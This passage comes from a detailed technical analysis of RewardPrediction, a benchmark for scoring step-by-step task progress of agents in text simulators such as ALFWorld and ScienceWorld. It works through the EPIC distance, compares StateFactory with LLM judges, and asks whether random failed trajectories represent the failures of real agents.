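where a is the action taken, and S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. If shaping has raised the reward for entering some state, it has also lowered the average reward for leaving it. The terms in brackets add the two together, and the shaping cancels. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward paid only at the goal with one that also guided the agent there step by step, and the distance was exactly 0.

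Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this replacement is unnecessary when the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. The expression then simplifies to R(s′) − E[R(S′)], the reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. They used this short form to test whether an image model could recognise a kneeling simulated robot. Shen and colleagues apply the same form to closeness scores.

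The short form of EPIC still ignores rescaling and constants, but it no longer removes potential shaping. This is useful for step scores because the gain γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ from the previous section is itself potential shaping. Full EPIC would treat every such gain as equivalent to zero reward, so it couldn't separate a good gain from a bad one. Comparing the closeness scores Φ directly avoids this problem.

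It also weakens the theory behind the distance. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent trained on reward B instead of reward A loses at most

16K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards, and K is at least 1 and grows if the test data miss situations that the trained agents would meet. In this setting, the result covers an agent that collects the closeness score itself after every step, and such an agent has a reason to stand still with the CD in its hand.

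The limit is also very loose. With labels like those of the potato pair, ‖R_A‖ is about 0.5, so the limit is at least 8D/(1 − γ). An agent that gets at most 1 per step can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. When the distance D is above 0.125, the limit is higher than this total, so it doesn't rule out the agent losing all of its reward.

Experiments give the distance better support. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues trained agents on four learned rewards. Two were within 0.1 of the true reward, and agents trained on them did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.4 or more, and agents trained on them did badly. Most of the RewardPrediction results lie between 0.1 and 0.4, where none of the four rewards fell.

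The same experiments show why a test needs both good and bad behaviour. The researchers designed a reward called Mirage that was correct almost everywhere but gave a higher reward at a false goal on the far side of a wall. Its distance from the true reward was under 0.001 on an expert's attempts, which never went near the false goal, 0.017 on random attempts, and 0.397 on behaviour that mixed the expert's actions with random ones. Agents trained on Mirage did fail. RewardPrediction also contains expert and random behaviour, but mostly in separate attempts.

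### Counting steps on the potato pair

Shen and colleagues include a baseline that ignores what happens in the simulator and gives step t of every attempt, positive or negative, the score t/T. Calculating its distance on the potato pair shows what the negative trajectory contributes and something about how the researchers compute their averages.

Each attempt has seven steps, so the scores are 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, twice over. Rescaling doesn't affect a correlation, so it is easier to use 1 to 7. With both attempts in one list of 14 steps:

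- The average score is 4, and the average label is 4.5/14 = 0.321.
- The squared deviations of the scores add up to 56, and those of the labels to 2.08.
- The products of the deviations add up to 4.17.

This gives ρ = 4.17 / √(56 × 2.08) = 0.39, and D = √(0.61/2) = 0.55.

On the positive trajectory alone, the same scores have a correlation of 0.99 and a distance of 0.08. The distance is above 0 only because of the trip to the toaster. On the negative trajectory alone, the correlation is undefined because all the labels are 0, so their deviations are 0 and the formula divides by 0.

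Shen and colleagues describe the reported figure as the average distance "across all trajectories". Taken literally, this would require a distance for each trajectory, but the flat ALFWorld negatives don't have one. The results suggest that the researchers instead join the two attempts in each pair before computing the correlation. Their ALFWorld average for the step-counting baseline is 0.532, close to the 0.55 for the joined potato pair.

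The other obvious ways of handling the negatives don't fit:

- Leaving them out would give step counting an average near 0.1.
- Treating each undefined correlation as 0 would give every ALFWorld negative a distance of 0.707. Step counting would then get about 0.39 on the potato pair, and no predictor could average less than 0.35 in ALFWorld, yet the best reported average is 0.178.

The joined calculation also works for other pairs. For a long expert solution without padding and an equally long negative, ρ approaches 1/√5 and the distance approaches 0.526. With a six-step solution and up to three random steps, the distance ranges from 0.48 to 0.57, depending on where the random steps are placed. The ScienceWorld pair with the wolf gives 0.52 when joined, compared with the reported ScienceWorld average of 0.508.

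This is still an inference, because the paper doesn't describe how the trajectories were joined. Putting all the ALFWorld trajectories into one long list would give step counting a similar result, but leave nothing to average.

If a predictor outputs the same number throughout both attempts, its correlation is undefined even when the attempts are joined. The researchers probably record such cases as ρ = 0, because several of the reported averages for trained models are 0.706 or 0.707.

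The choice between joined and separate scoring matters because robotics research has already shown that tests without negative examples can mislead. A common measure, value-order correlation, checks whether a model's progress scores rise in the order of the video frames. *RoboValue* (2026) points out that a model can do well on this measure in successful recordings by raising its score with time, regardless of what the robot does. The benchmark therefore plays each recording forwards and then backwards and checks that the score comes down again. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a predictor whose score always rises outscored half of the specialised models that work from a single camera view.

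### Five predictors that aren't perfect

Joining the attempts solves the problem of step counting but leaves a milder one, because a predictor can score well just by recognising which attempt is the expert's. In the potato pair, the difference between the two attempts' averages accounts for 69% of the variance in the labels. The rise from 0.17 to 1 within the positive attempt accounts for the other 31%.

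The table compares invented predictors on the potato pair, using the distance and three simpler measures. Every predictor's score is 0 before the first action. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the score rises if the action made progress and doesn't rise if it made none. The false-positive rate is the share of the eight steps without progress (seven in the negative attempt, plus the final trip to the toaster) at which the score rises. A pair is correctly ranked if the positive attempt has the higher final score.

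| Predictor | D | Step accuracy | False-positive rate | Correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces every label | 0 | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Reproduces the positive labels, but adds 0.05 per step on the negative | 0.14 | 50% | 88% | Yes |
| Share of goal conditions met (potato hot, potato on table) | 0.21 | 71% | 0% | Yes |
| Always 1 on the positive, always 0 on the negative | 0.29 | 64% | 0% | Yes |
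| Counts steps | 0.55 | 43% | 100% | Tie |
| Always 0 | Undefined | 57% | 0% | Tie |

The predictor in the second row is worrying because it gives credit for every random action in the negative attempt. After seven of these actions, it rates the potato task as 35% complete. An LLM judge that adds a few points whenever the log gets longer would behave like this. Yet the predictor's distance of 0.14 is better than any ALFWorld average that Shen and colleagues report. An agent using these scores would have little reason to stop taking irrelevant actions such as opening drawers, which is the problem step scores are supposed to solve.

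The predictor that gives a constant 1 or 0 has no information about individual steps after the first, yet its distance of 0.29 is about the same as StateFactory's ALFWorld average of 0.285. An average distance near 0.29 therefore doesn't by itself show that a predictor follows progress from step to step. This doesn't mean that StateFactory gives constant scores, and a real predictor couldn't identify the expert trajectory so confidently from one command.

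The false-positive rate is enough to identify the drifting predictor immediately. But a predictor can get a perfect rate by never giving any credit, so a second measure is needed. *ProcessBench*, a test for judges of mathematical reasoning, combines two accuracies to avoid this problem. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the judge has to find the earliest error in a solution or confirm that there is none, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. A judge that never reports an error gets 0% on the flawed solutions and therefore 0 overall. However, the method ignores everything after the earliest error, and it is hard to say which step of the random walk around the kitchen would be the error.

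Ranking accuracy is the least detailed of these measures. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses it on pairs of complete attempts by tool-using agents, including mistakes the agents made on their own. It suits picking the best of several finished attempts, but it can't show where in an attempt the progress happened. The four predictors at the top of the table all get perfect scores on it.

Step accuracy depends heavily on who labels the steps and how common each label is. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 attempts by tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two people labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

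Fan and colleagues' labelling rules give −1 to repeating a failed action without changing strategy. A reasonable search that turns up little gets 0, or +1 if it meaningfully narrows down the possibilities. Applied to ALFWorld, these rules would give different labels to the fifth identical failed command and the first look into an empty drawer. RewardPrediction gives both the same label because neither changes how close the task is to completion.

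The drawback is that a judge can score well by approving every step. In one of the four sets of tasks, which tests how well agents call software functions, people marked 91.8% of the steps in successful attempts as correct. A judge that always answered +1 would be right on all of those. The language models that Fan and colleagues tested tended to give positive labels, and they had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones.

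Human labels are also expensive. *RLAnything* measures step accuracy in ALFWorld against labels from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model than the reward model under test. If both models rate a pointless action as sensible, the test counts the reward model's rating as correct.

A simple check is to measure the average gap between score and label, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) does for video. This would catch a predictor that gives 0.60 to a random walk, but it would also give ranking models a large error just because their scores use a different scale. It also doesn't penalize a predictor for giving no information. On the potato pair, always answering 0 has the same average error as counting steps, 0.32.

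*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* gives another reason to avoid measures based on time order, because they can penalise a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. RewardPrediction's formula avoids this problem by comparing scores with labels, but its data has few cases where a score should fall. No label falls in the 18 trajectories that Shen and colleagues print, since the expert never undoes its own work and the random policy rarely has any work to undo. A predictor that kept its score at 0.67 while the agent put the hot potato in the fridge would not be penalised on these examples.

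## How accurately do current predictors score the labelled trajectories?

Of the predictors that Shen and colleagues tested without training them on the benchmark's simulators, StateFactory gives the scores closest to the labels in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A reward model trained on all five simulators does much better than StateFactory in ALFWorld and about equally well in ScienceWorld. The table gives the reported distances (D) and the correlations calculated from them as ρ = 1 − 2D². The judge and StateFactory both run on gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers.

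| Predictor | ALFWorld D | ALFWorld ρ | ScienceWorld D | ScienceWorld ρ | Average D, five simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counting | 0.532 | 0.43 | 0.508 | 0.48 | 0.540 |
| VLWM-critic | 0.823 | −0.35 | 0.673 | 0.09 | 0.738 |
| LLM judge | 0.366 | 0.73 | 0.391 | 0.69 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.84 | 0.288 | 0.83 | 0.297 |
| Reward model trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.94 | 0.283 | 0.84 | 0.282 |

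The correlations are slightly too high. Each D is an average over many pairs, and converting that average to a correlation gives an upper bound on the average correlation.

The distances have no error bars. If D varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), each ScienceWorld average would have a standard error of about 0.01. Chance could then explain the difference between 0.288 and 0.283, but not StateFactory's far larger lead over the judge.

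Shen and colleagues describe StateFactory as approaching the accuracy of the fully trained model. This is true of the averages across five simulators, mostly because the trained model does badly at block stacking (an error of 0.489). Without block stacking, the average error is 0.265 for StateFactory and 0.231 for the trained model, and the gap is wider in ALFWorld.

### A critic that does worse than guessing

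Chen and colleagues trained VLWM-critic on plans for everyday tasks, some with irrelevant steps added. Its scores tend to fall as the labels rise in ALFWorld, and more strongly so in TextWorld, where its distance is 0.896 and its correlation is −0.61. Its correlations in the other three simulators are positive but below 0.2. Random numbers would do better on average, with a distance near 0.7.

This is odd, because the critic had some success with unfamiliar robot plans, many of them for household tasks. In Chen and colleagues' own test, it identified the moment of completion in 72.9% of those plans, compared with 12.3% by chance.

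A sign error could explain the critic's negative correlations. The critic outputs a cost, so its sign has to be reversed before it is compared with progress labels. Shen and colleagues' appendix on the baselines covers step counting, trained reward models and judges, but not this conversion. Reversing the sign changes a distance D to √(1 − D²). ALFWorld would improve from 0.823 to about 0.57 and TextWorld from 0.896 to about 0.44, but ScienceWorld would worsen from 0.673 to about 0.74. The overall average would be around 0.65, still worse than counting steps.

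The format of the text probably affects accuracy too. Chen and colleagues trained the critic on plans that describe how each action changes the world. When they removed those descriptions, its accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.1% overall, and from 90.1% to 64.0% on one set of kitchen recordings. ALFWorld's replies are much terser than the descriptions in the critic's training plans.

The abstract's first headline result, repeated in the ICML 2026 listing, is that StateFactory's distance is 60% lower than VLWM-critic's. The percentage is calculated correctly, but VLWM-critic does worse than random numbers, so beating it says little about StateFactory's accuracy. The 45% reduction relative to step counting is more useful.

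### Trained models outside their own simulator

Shen and colleagues also tested each of their single-simulator reward models on all five simulators. The right-hand columns below are calculated from their results.

| Trained on | D in its own simulator | Average D in the other four | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.543 | 156% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.305 | 0.613 | 101% |
| Online shopping | 0.242 | 0.686 | 183% |
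| Block stacking | 0.472 | 0.545 | 15% |
| TextWorld | 0.203 | 0.616 | 203% |

The paper reports an average error increase of 138% on unseen tasks, but its table doesn't yield that figure. The mean of the five increases given above is 132%. Comparing each result with that of the model trained on the simulator being tested gives 128%, and calculating the increase from the overall averages gives 109%. The conclusion still holds, since the error at least doubles by every method.

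Percentage increases are also a poor measure of this failure. A useless predictor has a distance of about 0.707, so a model that starts at 0.203 can more than triple its error before it is useless, while one that starts at 0.472 can add only about 50%. The block-stacking model's increase is small mostly because its error is already high on block stacking.

Step counting is a better baseline, and 16 of the 20 results outside a model's own simulator are worse than it. The ALFWorld model scores 0.542 in ScienceWorld, where counting steps scores 0.508 (lower is better). The ScienceWorld model scores 0.506 in ALFWorld, where counting scores 0.532. Training on either simulator therefore gives almost no benefit in the other. The best transfer is from ALFWorld to TextWorld, at 0.414, which makes sense because ALFWorld runs on TextWorld's engine and shares some of its wording. Transfer from TextWorld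 to ALFWorld is weaker, at 0.523.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these models learn the surface patterns of one simulator instead of a general idea of progress. The model trained on all five simulators doesn't contradict this, because the benchmark has no unseen simulator to test it on. Shen and colleagues also say the models were trained on RewardPrediction itself, so if the training examples included any test pairs, the models' scores on the simulators they were trained on are too high.

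*AgentRM* offers some evidence that trained models can transfer. Its reward model was trained on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a shopping simulator together, and it helped agents in BabyAI, a grid world whose tasks resemble some of those in training. In the same study, using an untrained judge with 8 billion parameters to pick the best of five attempts lowered overall performance by 0.6 points compared with not searching. Training on several similar simulators may therefore help in a related one. Transfer from shopping to household tasks is harder. Shen and colleagues' shopping model gets 0.707 in ALFWorld, which means its scores are uninformative there.

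### How much does the structure help?

StateFactory filters the text, groups it by object and separates each object's attributes. Shen and colleagues tested these stages by changing the form of the state while keeping the same language model:

| Form of the state | ALFWorld D | ScienceWorld D | Average D, five simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Filtered sentences | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
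| Sentences grouped by object | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The average improves at every stage, but block stacking exaggerates the effect of structure. Grouping the sentences by object reduces the distance from 0.72 to 0.45 in block stacking, but makes the score slightly worse in ALFWorld. Filtering accounts for 0.18 of the total improvement of 0.21 in ALFWorld, and for 0.10 of 0.16 in ScienceWorld. For household tasks, a plain list of relevant sentences would get most of the benefit.

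Shen and colleagues attribute the first improvement to the removal of distracting text, but it probably also comes from memory of earlier observations. The filtering prompts include an instruction to keep objects that are no longer in view, while the raw version uses the simulator's output unchanged. The potato pair ends with two identical toaster visits. The raw text can't distinguish them, but a filtered list could, because it can still include the hot potato on the table. Testing a version that keeps every old observation without filtering would separate the two effects.

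It is clearer why the last stage, separating attributes, should help. If one sentence covers a mug's colour and its location, moving the mug changes only part of the sentence, and the similarity score may barely change. Giving the location its own entry makes the change visible. Separating attributes lowers the distance from 0.33 to 0.28 in ALFWorld and from 0.33 to 0.29 in ScienceWorld.

Misread goals explain little of the remaining error. When Shen and colleagues replaced the interpreted goal with the actual final state of the expert's solution, the distance fell by only 0.02 in each simulator, to 0.26 in ALFWorld and 0.27 in ScienceWorld. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. As the previous section showed, a predictor that tracks the potato task's goal conditions perfectly still has a distance of 0.21, because it gives no credit for walking.

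The choice of embedding model affects accuracy mainly when the model is poor. Three of the five models that Shen and colleagues tried score 0.28 in ALFWorld and 0.29 in ScienceWorld, where lower is better. The worst, embedding-gemma-300m, scores 0.45 and 0.47. To find out why, they measured how often each model rated a sentence about the state as closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor. The rate was 67% for embedding-gemma-300m and 76% to 83% for the others.

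Shen and colleagues describe the link between this test and reward accuracy as strict, which is too strong. The model with the highest paraphrase score comes second on RewardPrediction, and the third- and fourth-placed models also swap places. The test identifies the one poor model but doesn't reliably rank the rest. They chose their embedding model from this comparison on the benchmark itself, but because of the three-way tie, the choice gave them no advantage in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld.

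### StateFactory against the judge

The second headline figure is that StateFactory's distance is 8% lower than the LLM judge's. That average hides a split:

- In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and online shopping, it is 22% to 26% lower.
- In block stacking it is 18% higher, at 0.427 against 0.363.
- In TextWorld it is 75% higher, at 0.201 against 0.115.

So 8% understates the advantage for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Shen and colleagues suggest that TextWorld suits the judge because its tasks resemble checklists. StateFactory probably does worse in block stacking because many of the sentences differ only in a colour, which an embedding model can easily miss. The embedding model embedding-gemma-300m does badly almost everywhere. The choice among the other four matters most in block stacking, where they range from 0.41 to 0.54. They differ by at most 0.05 in any other simulator.

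More seriously, StateFactory's advantage depends on the language model that extracts the state. With Qwen3-14B, its average distance is 0.58, which is worse than counting steps. The same model used as a judge has much lower distances, 0.349 when it reasons first and 0.424 when it answers immediately.

gpt-oss-20b shows the same dependence. At low reasoning effort, StateFactory averages 0.36 and the judge 0.324, so the judge wins. Raising the effort to medium lowers StateFactory's distance to 0.30 and the judge's only to 0.322. In ALFWorld, the two methods are level at low effort, at about 0.37 each, and the whole of StateFactory's lead appears when the model thinks for longer. In ScienceWorld, StateFactory is already ahead at low effort, by 0.35 to 0.394.

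StateFactory benefits more from a model trained to reason than from a larger one. It averages 0.55 with a standard 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, hardly better than with the 14-billion one, and improves to 0.41 with a version of the larger model trained to reason. With all three models, StateFactory is less accurate than the reasoning Qwen3-14B judge.

A likely reason is that errors can accumulate more easily in StateFactory. It feeds its description of the world back into the next step, so if a weak model drops the potato from that description, the potato may stay missing until the agent sees it again. A judge rereads the whole log at every step, so it can misjudge one step and still score the next correctly.

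StateFactory also makes three model calls per step, while the judge makes one. A fairer comparison would average three answers from the judge, which should also smooth out some of the jumps in its scores. So far, the evidence shows only that structured tracking beats a single judgment in these two simulators, with one particular model at medium effort.

### Newer judges on other tests

The largest judge in Shen and colleagues' comparison has about 20 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Figures from later studies of judges cannot be converted into distances on RewardPrediction because those studies use other tasks and labels, but they help show which judgments are easy.

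Choosing the more advanced of two situations is one of the easy tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, none trained for it. On average, the models chose correctly in 90.8% of ALFWorld pairs and 94.3% of ScienceWorld pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The two situations could come from different attempts, so a model couldn't simply choose the later step.

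Matching a single situation to the right milestone in an ordered list was harder than comparing pairs. Average accuracy was 77.4% in ALFWorld and 72.0% in ScienceWorld, compared with 20.0% and 15.3% for guessing. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, reached 88.0% and 85.3%. MiMo-VL-7B ranked 92.7% of the ALFWorld pairs correctly but found the right milestone only 58.0% of the time.

These tests leave out the hardest case for detecting irrelevant actions. Zhao and colleagues removed ALFWorld pairs whose progress was nearly tied, which is sensible when the judge has to choose which situation is further along. But the situations just before and after an irrelevant action are tied almost by definition. A judge could therefore get every remaining pair right and still score an irrelevant action, such as opening a drawer, as slight progress.

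Judging single steps is much harder, at least for the model tested in *RLAnything*. Before any training as a judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct chose between two labels for each of an ALFWorld agent's steps and agreed with a stronger model on 47.0% of them. Training it alongside the agent raised agreement to 56.4%. A different model judging computer-use steps in the same study started at 86.0%, so not all step judges have this problem.

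Small agents also seem to estimate their own progress poorly. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compared agents' progress estimates in successful and failed attempts. Before training, the average gap was between −0.01 and 1.86 percentage points, so the estimates were almost useless for telling the two groups apart. After the researchers trained agents to assess their progress in hindsight, the gap grew to 6.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 31.6 for a 3-billion model and 19.3 for a 7-billion model. Even accurate estimates could have a gap below 100 points, because a failed attempt can include real progress.

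Newer models make different mistakes. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents report which stage a task had reached, and checked the reports against the simulator's state. Midway through telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at most 11.5% of the time, usually because they reported that work hadn't started. GPT-6 Astra was right every time midway through, once the researchers ignored a formatting problem. After the task ended, it was right only 48.1% of the time, and its errors all named an earlier stage.

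These agents were reporting on their own work, and a separate judge might do better. But RewardPrediction would barely penalise this kind of error. On the potato pair, a predictor that matches every label until the last walk, then keeps its score at 0.83 after the potato is on the table, has a distance of only 0.06. With this predictor, an agent that stops only at a score of 1 would keep walking around the kitchen.

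## Do random bad trajectories stand in for the failures of real agents?

Random bad trajectories represent the failures of real agents only in part. The failed attempts in RewardPrediction come from a random policy, while language models mostly fail through plausible actions. For example, they leave a potato unheated, put it in the wrong place, or do half the task and then repeat one command until they run out of steps. A predictor could give random trajectories low scores and still overrate these failures, so the accuracy figures in the previous section may not hold for real agents.

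### A cold potato on the right table

Suppose an agent has to put a hot potato on the dining table and skips the microwave. It goes to the countertop, takes the potato, goes to the table, puts the potato down and examines the table three times. The planner's score, which depends on how many commands remain, rises to 0.33 when the agent takes the potato. It falls to 0.17 when the agent puts the cold potato down, because the agent will have to pick it up again.

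StateFactory's formula would do the opposite. With the invented similarity values from the earlier example, a cold potato in the agent's hand scores 0.35. Once the potato is on the table, its location matches the goal exactly but its temperature still scores 0.30, so its score rises to (1.00 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. The agent gains 0.30 for this mistake, the same as it would for putting down a hot potato.

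The table below shows how four of the invented predictors from the benchmark section perform when this attempt replaces the random one in the potato pair. The labels for the new attempt are the planner's scores.

| Predictor | D, random failure | D, cold-potato failure | D on the cold-potato failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the positive labels, but adds 0.05 per step on the failure | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
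| Share of goal conditions met | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Always 1 on the success, always 0 on the failure | 0.29 | 0.39 | Undefined |
| Counts steps | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The predictor that checks goal conditions does twice as badly, because it counts the cold potato on the table as half of the task. The drifting predictor in the first row still gets an excellent score when the formula joins the two attempts. Its fault shows only when the distance is calculated for the failed attempt alone. That calculation is impossible for ALFWorld's random failures, whose labels are all 0, but it works here because the agent made some progress and then lost it.

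This is a single invented attempt, so it can't show how much the published distances would change. Shen and colleagues report no distances for failures by language-model agents.

### The case for random failures

Random failures need no annotators or model calls, which helped Shen and colleagues generate about 350,000 trajectories for training. They also don't depend on any particular language model, so they won't become outdated as agents improve. Failures by good agents are getting scarce in ALFWorld. Zhen and colleagues' trained agent fails about 2% of tasks, so collecting 336 failures from it would take roughly 15,000 attempts.

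The labels are also easy to defend, because a random policy seldom makes progress and the benchmark's filter removes most of the trajectories that do so by chance. A label of 0 is therefore nearly always an accurate measure of how close the task is to completion.

But the same filter removes the most useful failures, which are the attempts that partly succeed. If the random policy happened to take the potato and then get stuck, its attempt would match part of the expert's solution, and the researchers would discard it. The labels are clean largely because the data exclude such attempts.

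A score that rewards random behaviour is useless, so random failures make a reasonable first test. Passing it says little about the cold potato.

### Chance rarely loops

The random attempt in the potato pair is a decent search. Its seven commands reveal what is in or on four new places, and no observation repeats. By contrast, 72% of observations were duplicates in the failed ALFWorld attempts of the GiGPO agent that Dupty and colleagues studied.

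Loops are common in agent logs but very unlikely by chance. Suppose the policy chooses among 30 equally likely commands at every step. The probability that it immediately repeats a command four times, as the agent at desk 2 did, is 1 in 30⁴, or 1 in 810,000. If all 336 ALFWorld failures had seven steps, the chance that at least one contained such a loop would be about 1 in 800.

Rejected commands should also be rare in the random trajectories, because the random policy picks only from admissible actions. But in Jung and Jung's ScienceWorld tests, the simulator rejected between a fifth and nearly half of the agents' commands. The benchmark therefore barely tests whether a predictor gives credit for rejected commands, such as nine malformed attempts to pour paint.

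The ScienceWorld failures instead have an unmistakable style. Connecting air to a steel table and then trying to mix a door does not help an agent find a living thing, and a predictor could recognise such actions as bad without reading the goal. Hiding the goal from the predictor would be an easy way to test for this shortcut. If its accuracy barely dropped, it would mostly be recognising expert behaviour rather than measuring progress.

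The shortcut is a bigger concern for trained reward models, which learn from thousands of pairs built the same way, than for StateFactory or an untrained judge. But a general ability to recognise random behaviour can't fully explain their results, because it should help in every simulator, and outside the one they were trained on, these models mostly did worse than counting steps. They may instead have learned what random behaviour looks like in one simulator's wording.

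### The expert doesn't need to search

The expert walks straight to the potato, but an agent that has only read the list of receptacles would need luck to do the same. *RLAnything* describes an ALFWorld task on which the agent succeeds every time but still spends most of its steps looking for the object.

If most of the other expert solutions are as direct as this one, the benchmark's successful attempts contain very little purposeful search. Empty drawers then appear mainly in random failures, where their label is 0. That label is correct as a measure of closeness to the goal, since the potato is no nearer to the table. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a judgment of the action, or trains a model on pairs in which mainly the failed attempts open empty cabinets.

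A related problem is that linear labels treat every step of an expert's solution as equal progress, so finding the potato and walking to the microwave are each worth 0.17. For an agent that has to search, finding the potato is much more progress than walking to the microwave. If the potato is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and checking each place takes one command, the agent needs 5.5 commands on average to find it and five more to finish, for an expected total of 10.5.

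Measured by the expected number of commands left, progress looks like this:

- After one empty place, the agent expects 5 more checks and 5 other commands. Progress is 1 − 10/10.5 = 0.05.
- If it checks the same place again, it still expects 10 commands, so the gain is 0.
- When it finds the potato, 5 commands remain and progress jumps to 0.52.

By this measure, finding the potato early counts for about half of the task. A first look in the wrong place gets a little credit and a second look there gets none, a distinction that a step score needs to make. The measure's weakness is that it relies on assumed probabilities for where the potato is. A potato is more likely to be in a fridge than in a drawer, and any labelling scheme would have to decide how much more likely.

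Linear labels could also contradict each other. If an expert checked six empty places before finding the potato, its solution would have 12 steps and each check would earn 1/12, or about 0.08. A random attempt that checked the same six places would earn 0 for each.

### Failed attempts contain many good steps

Fan and colleagues had people label what real agents did. Their benchmark, AgentProcessBench, contains attempts at 200 tasks by five language models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. The tasks involve answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), calling software functions (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-Bench), so the benchmark tests the labelling method but not household or science agents.

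In the table, good steps are those labelled +1 and neutral steps are those labelled 0. The accuracy of always answering +1 is estimated from the reported shares and average lengths.

| Tasks | Good steps in failed attempts | Neutral steps in failed attempts | Accuracy of always answering +1 | Best of 20 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 9.9% | 53% | 76.7% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 10.2% | 38% | 79.7% |
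| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.9% | 77% | 81.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 4.7% | 66% | 83.4% |

People marked between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the steps in failed attempts as good. In RewardPrediction's ALFWorld failures, every step is labeled 0, so a predictor can do well on them by giving an attempt a low score early and never changing it. On real failures, that predictor would score many steps wrongly.

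A judge that approves everything would average about 58% across the four sets of tasks. Five of the 20 models average less than that, and only three models beat such a judge on BFCL. The best judge overall, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning, averages 81.6% on individual steps. It correctly locates the first error in 65.8% of attempts, including those where neither it nor the people found an error.

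Fan and colleagues also explain that judges have trouble with neutral steps because the value of such a step depends on what happens later, for example whether the agent goes on to use the evidence it found. The same is true of the empty drawer. Because neutral steps are so rare here, a judge can get most of them wrong and lose little overall accuracy.

One of Fan and colleagues' rules would suit ALFWorld well. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that puts down a cold potato and keeps examining the table would get −1 each time it examines the table.

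Even careful human labels have some noise. The annotators could see labels from three language models while labelling. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without those suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions introduced little bias, but the change of annotators and the harder labelling job could also have affected the 84.1% figure.

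### Letting a stronger model label ALFWorld

In ALFWorld, *RLAnything*'s judge can count a first look in a plausible drawer as a good step, which RewardPrediction's labels don't allow. *RLAnything*'s general definition is stricter and gives −1 for an error or for no progress toward the goal. The judge could therefore score a look in an empty drawer as good or bad, depending on how it interprets "progress".

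The reward model's agreement with Qwen3-32B's labels started slightly below 50%. Slightly more than half of the later improvement came from training the reward model alongside the agent, and the rest came from also adjusting the difficulty of the tasks. These results don't measure how often people would agree with Qwen3-32B about an ALFWorld search.

A further experiment suggests that sensible steps and steps that lead to success are partly different. It varied how strongly the reward model's training emphasised step quality relative to the final outcome. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the model's agreement with the step labels from 51.8% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting the outcome from 62.5% to 60.2%. The drop in outcome accuracy is small, but it fits what happens in a search, where an agent can look in sensible places and still run out of steps.

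### Finding the step that lost the task

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentErrorBench, a set of failed attempts by real agents with labels for what went wrong. It comes closest to providing what RewardPrediction lacks. *AgentDebug*, a later version of the work, sorts the errors into failures of memory, reflection, planning and action, plus failures of the surrounding system such as hitting the step limit.

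The 200 failed attempts include 100 from ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA and 50 from a shopping simulator, but none from ScienceWorld. Each has a critical step, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to find that step from the full record of the attempt, and counted an answer as correct only if it named the exact step.

| Method | ALFWorld failures with the right step |
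|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted directly | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted directly | 15% each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted directly | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted directly | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted directly | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted directly | 9% |
| AgentDebugger, running on Qwen3-235B | 21% |
| TrajDebug, running on Qwen3-235B | 26% |

Picking a step at random from a 60-step attempt would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the models are using some information in the log. With 100 attempts, the 7-point gap between TrajDebug and Gemini could be chance. The gap between TrajDebug and the same Qwen model prompted directly is harder to explain by chance. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

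Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. The ALFWorld failures average 60.00 steps, which suggests that they all ran to the same limit. If an agent fails by opening and closing a fridge until it runs out of steps, it could have recovered at almost any point in the loop, so naming one step as the cause is partly arbitrary. A model that chooses the step after the labeled one gets no credit.

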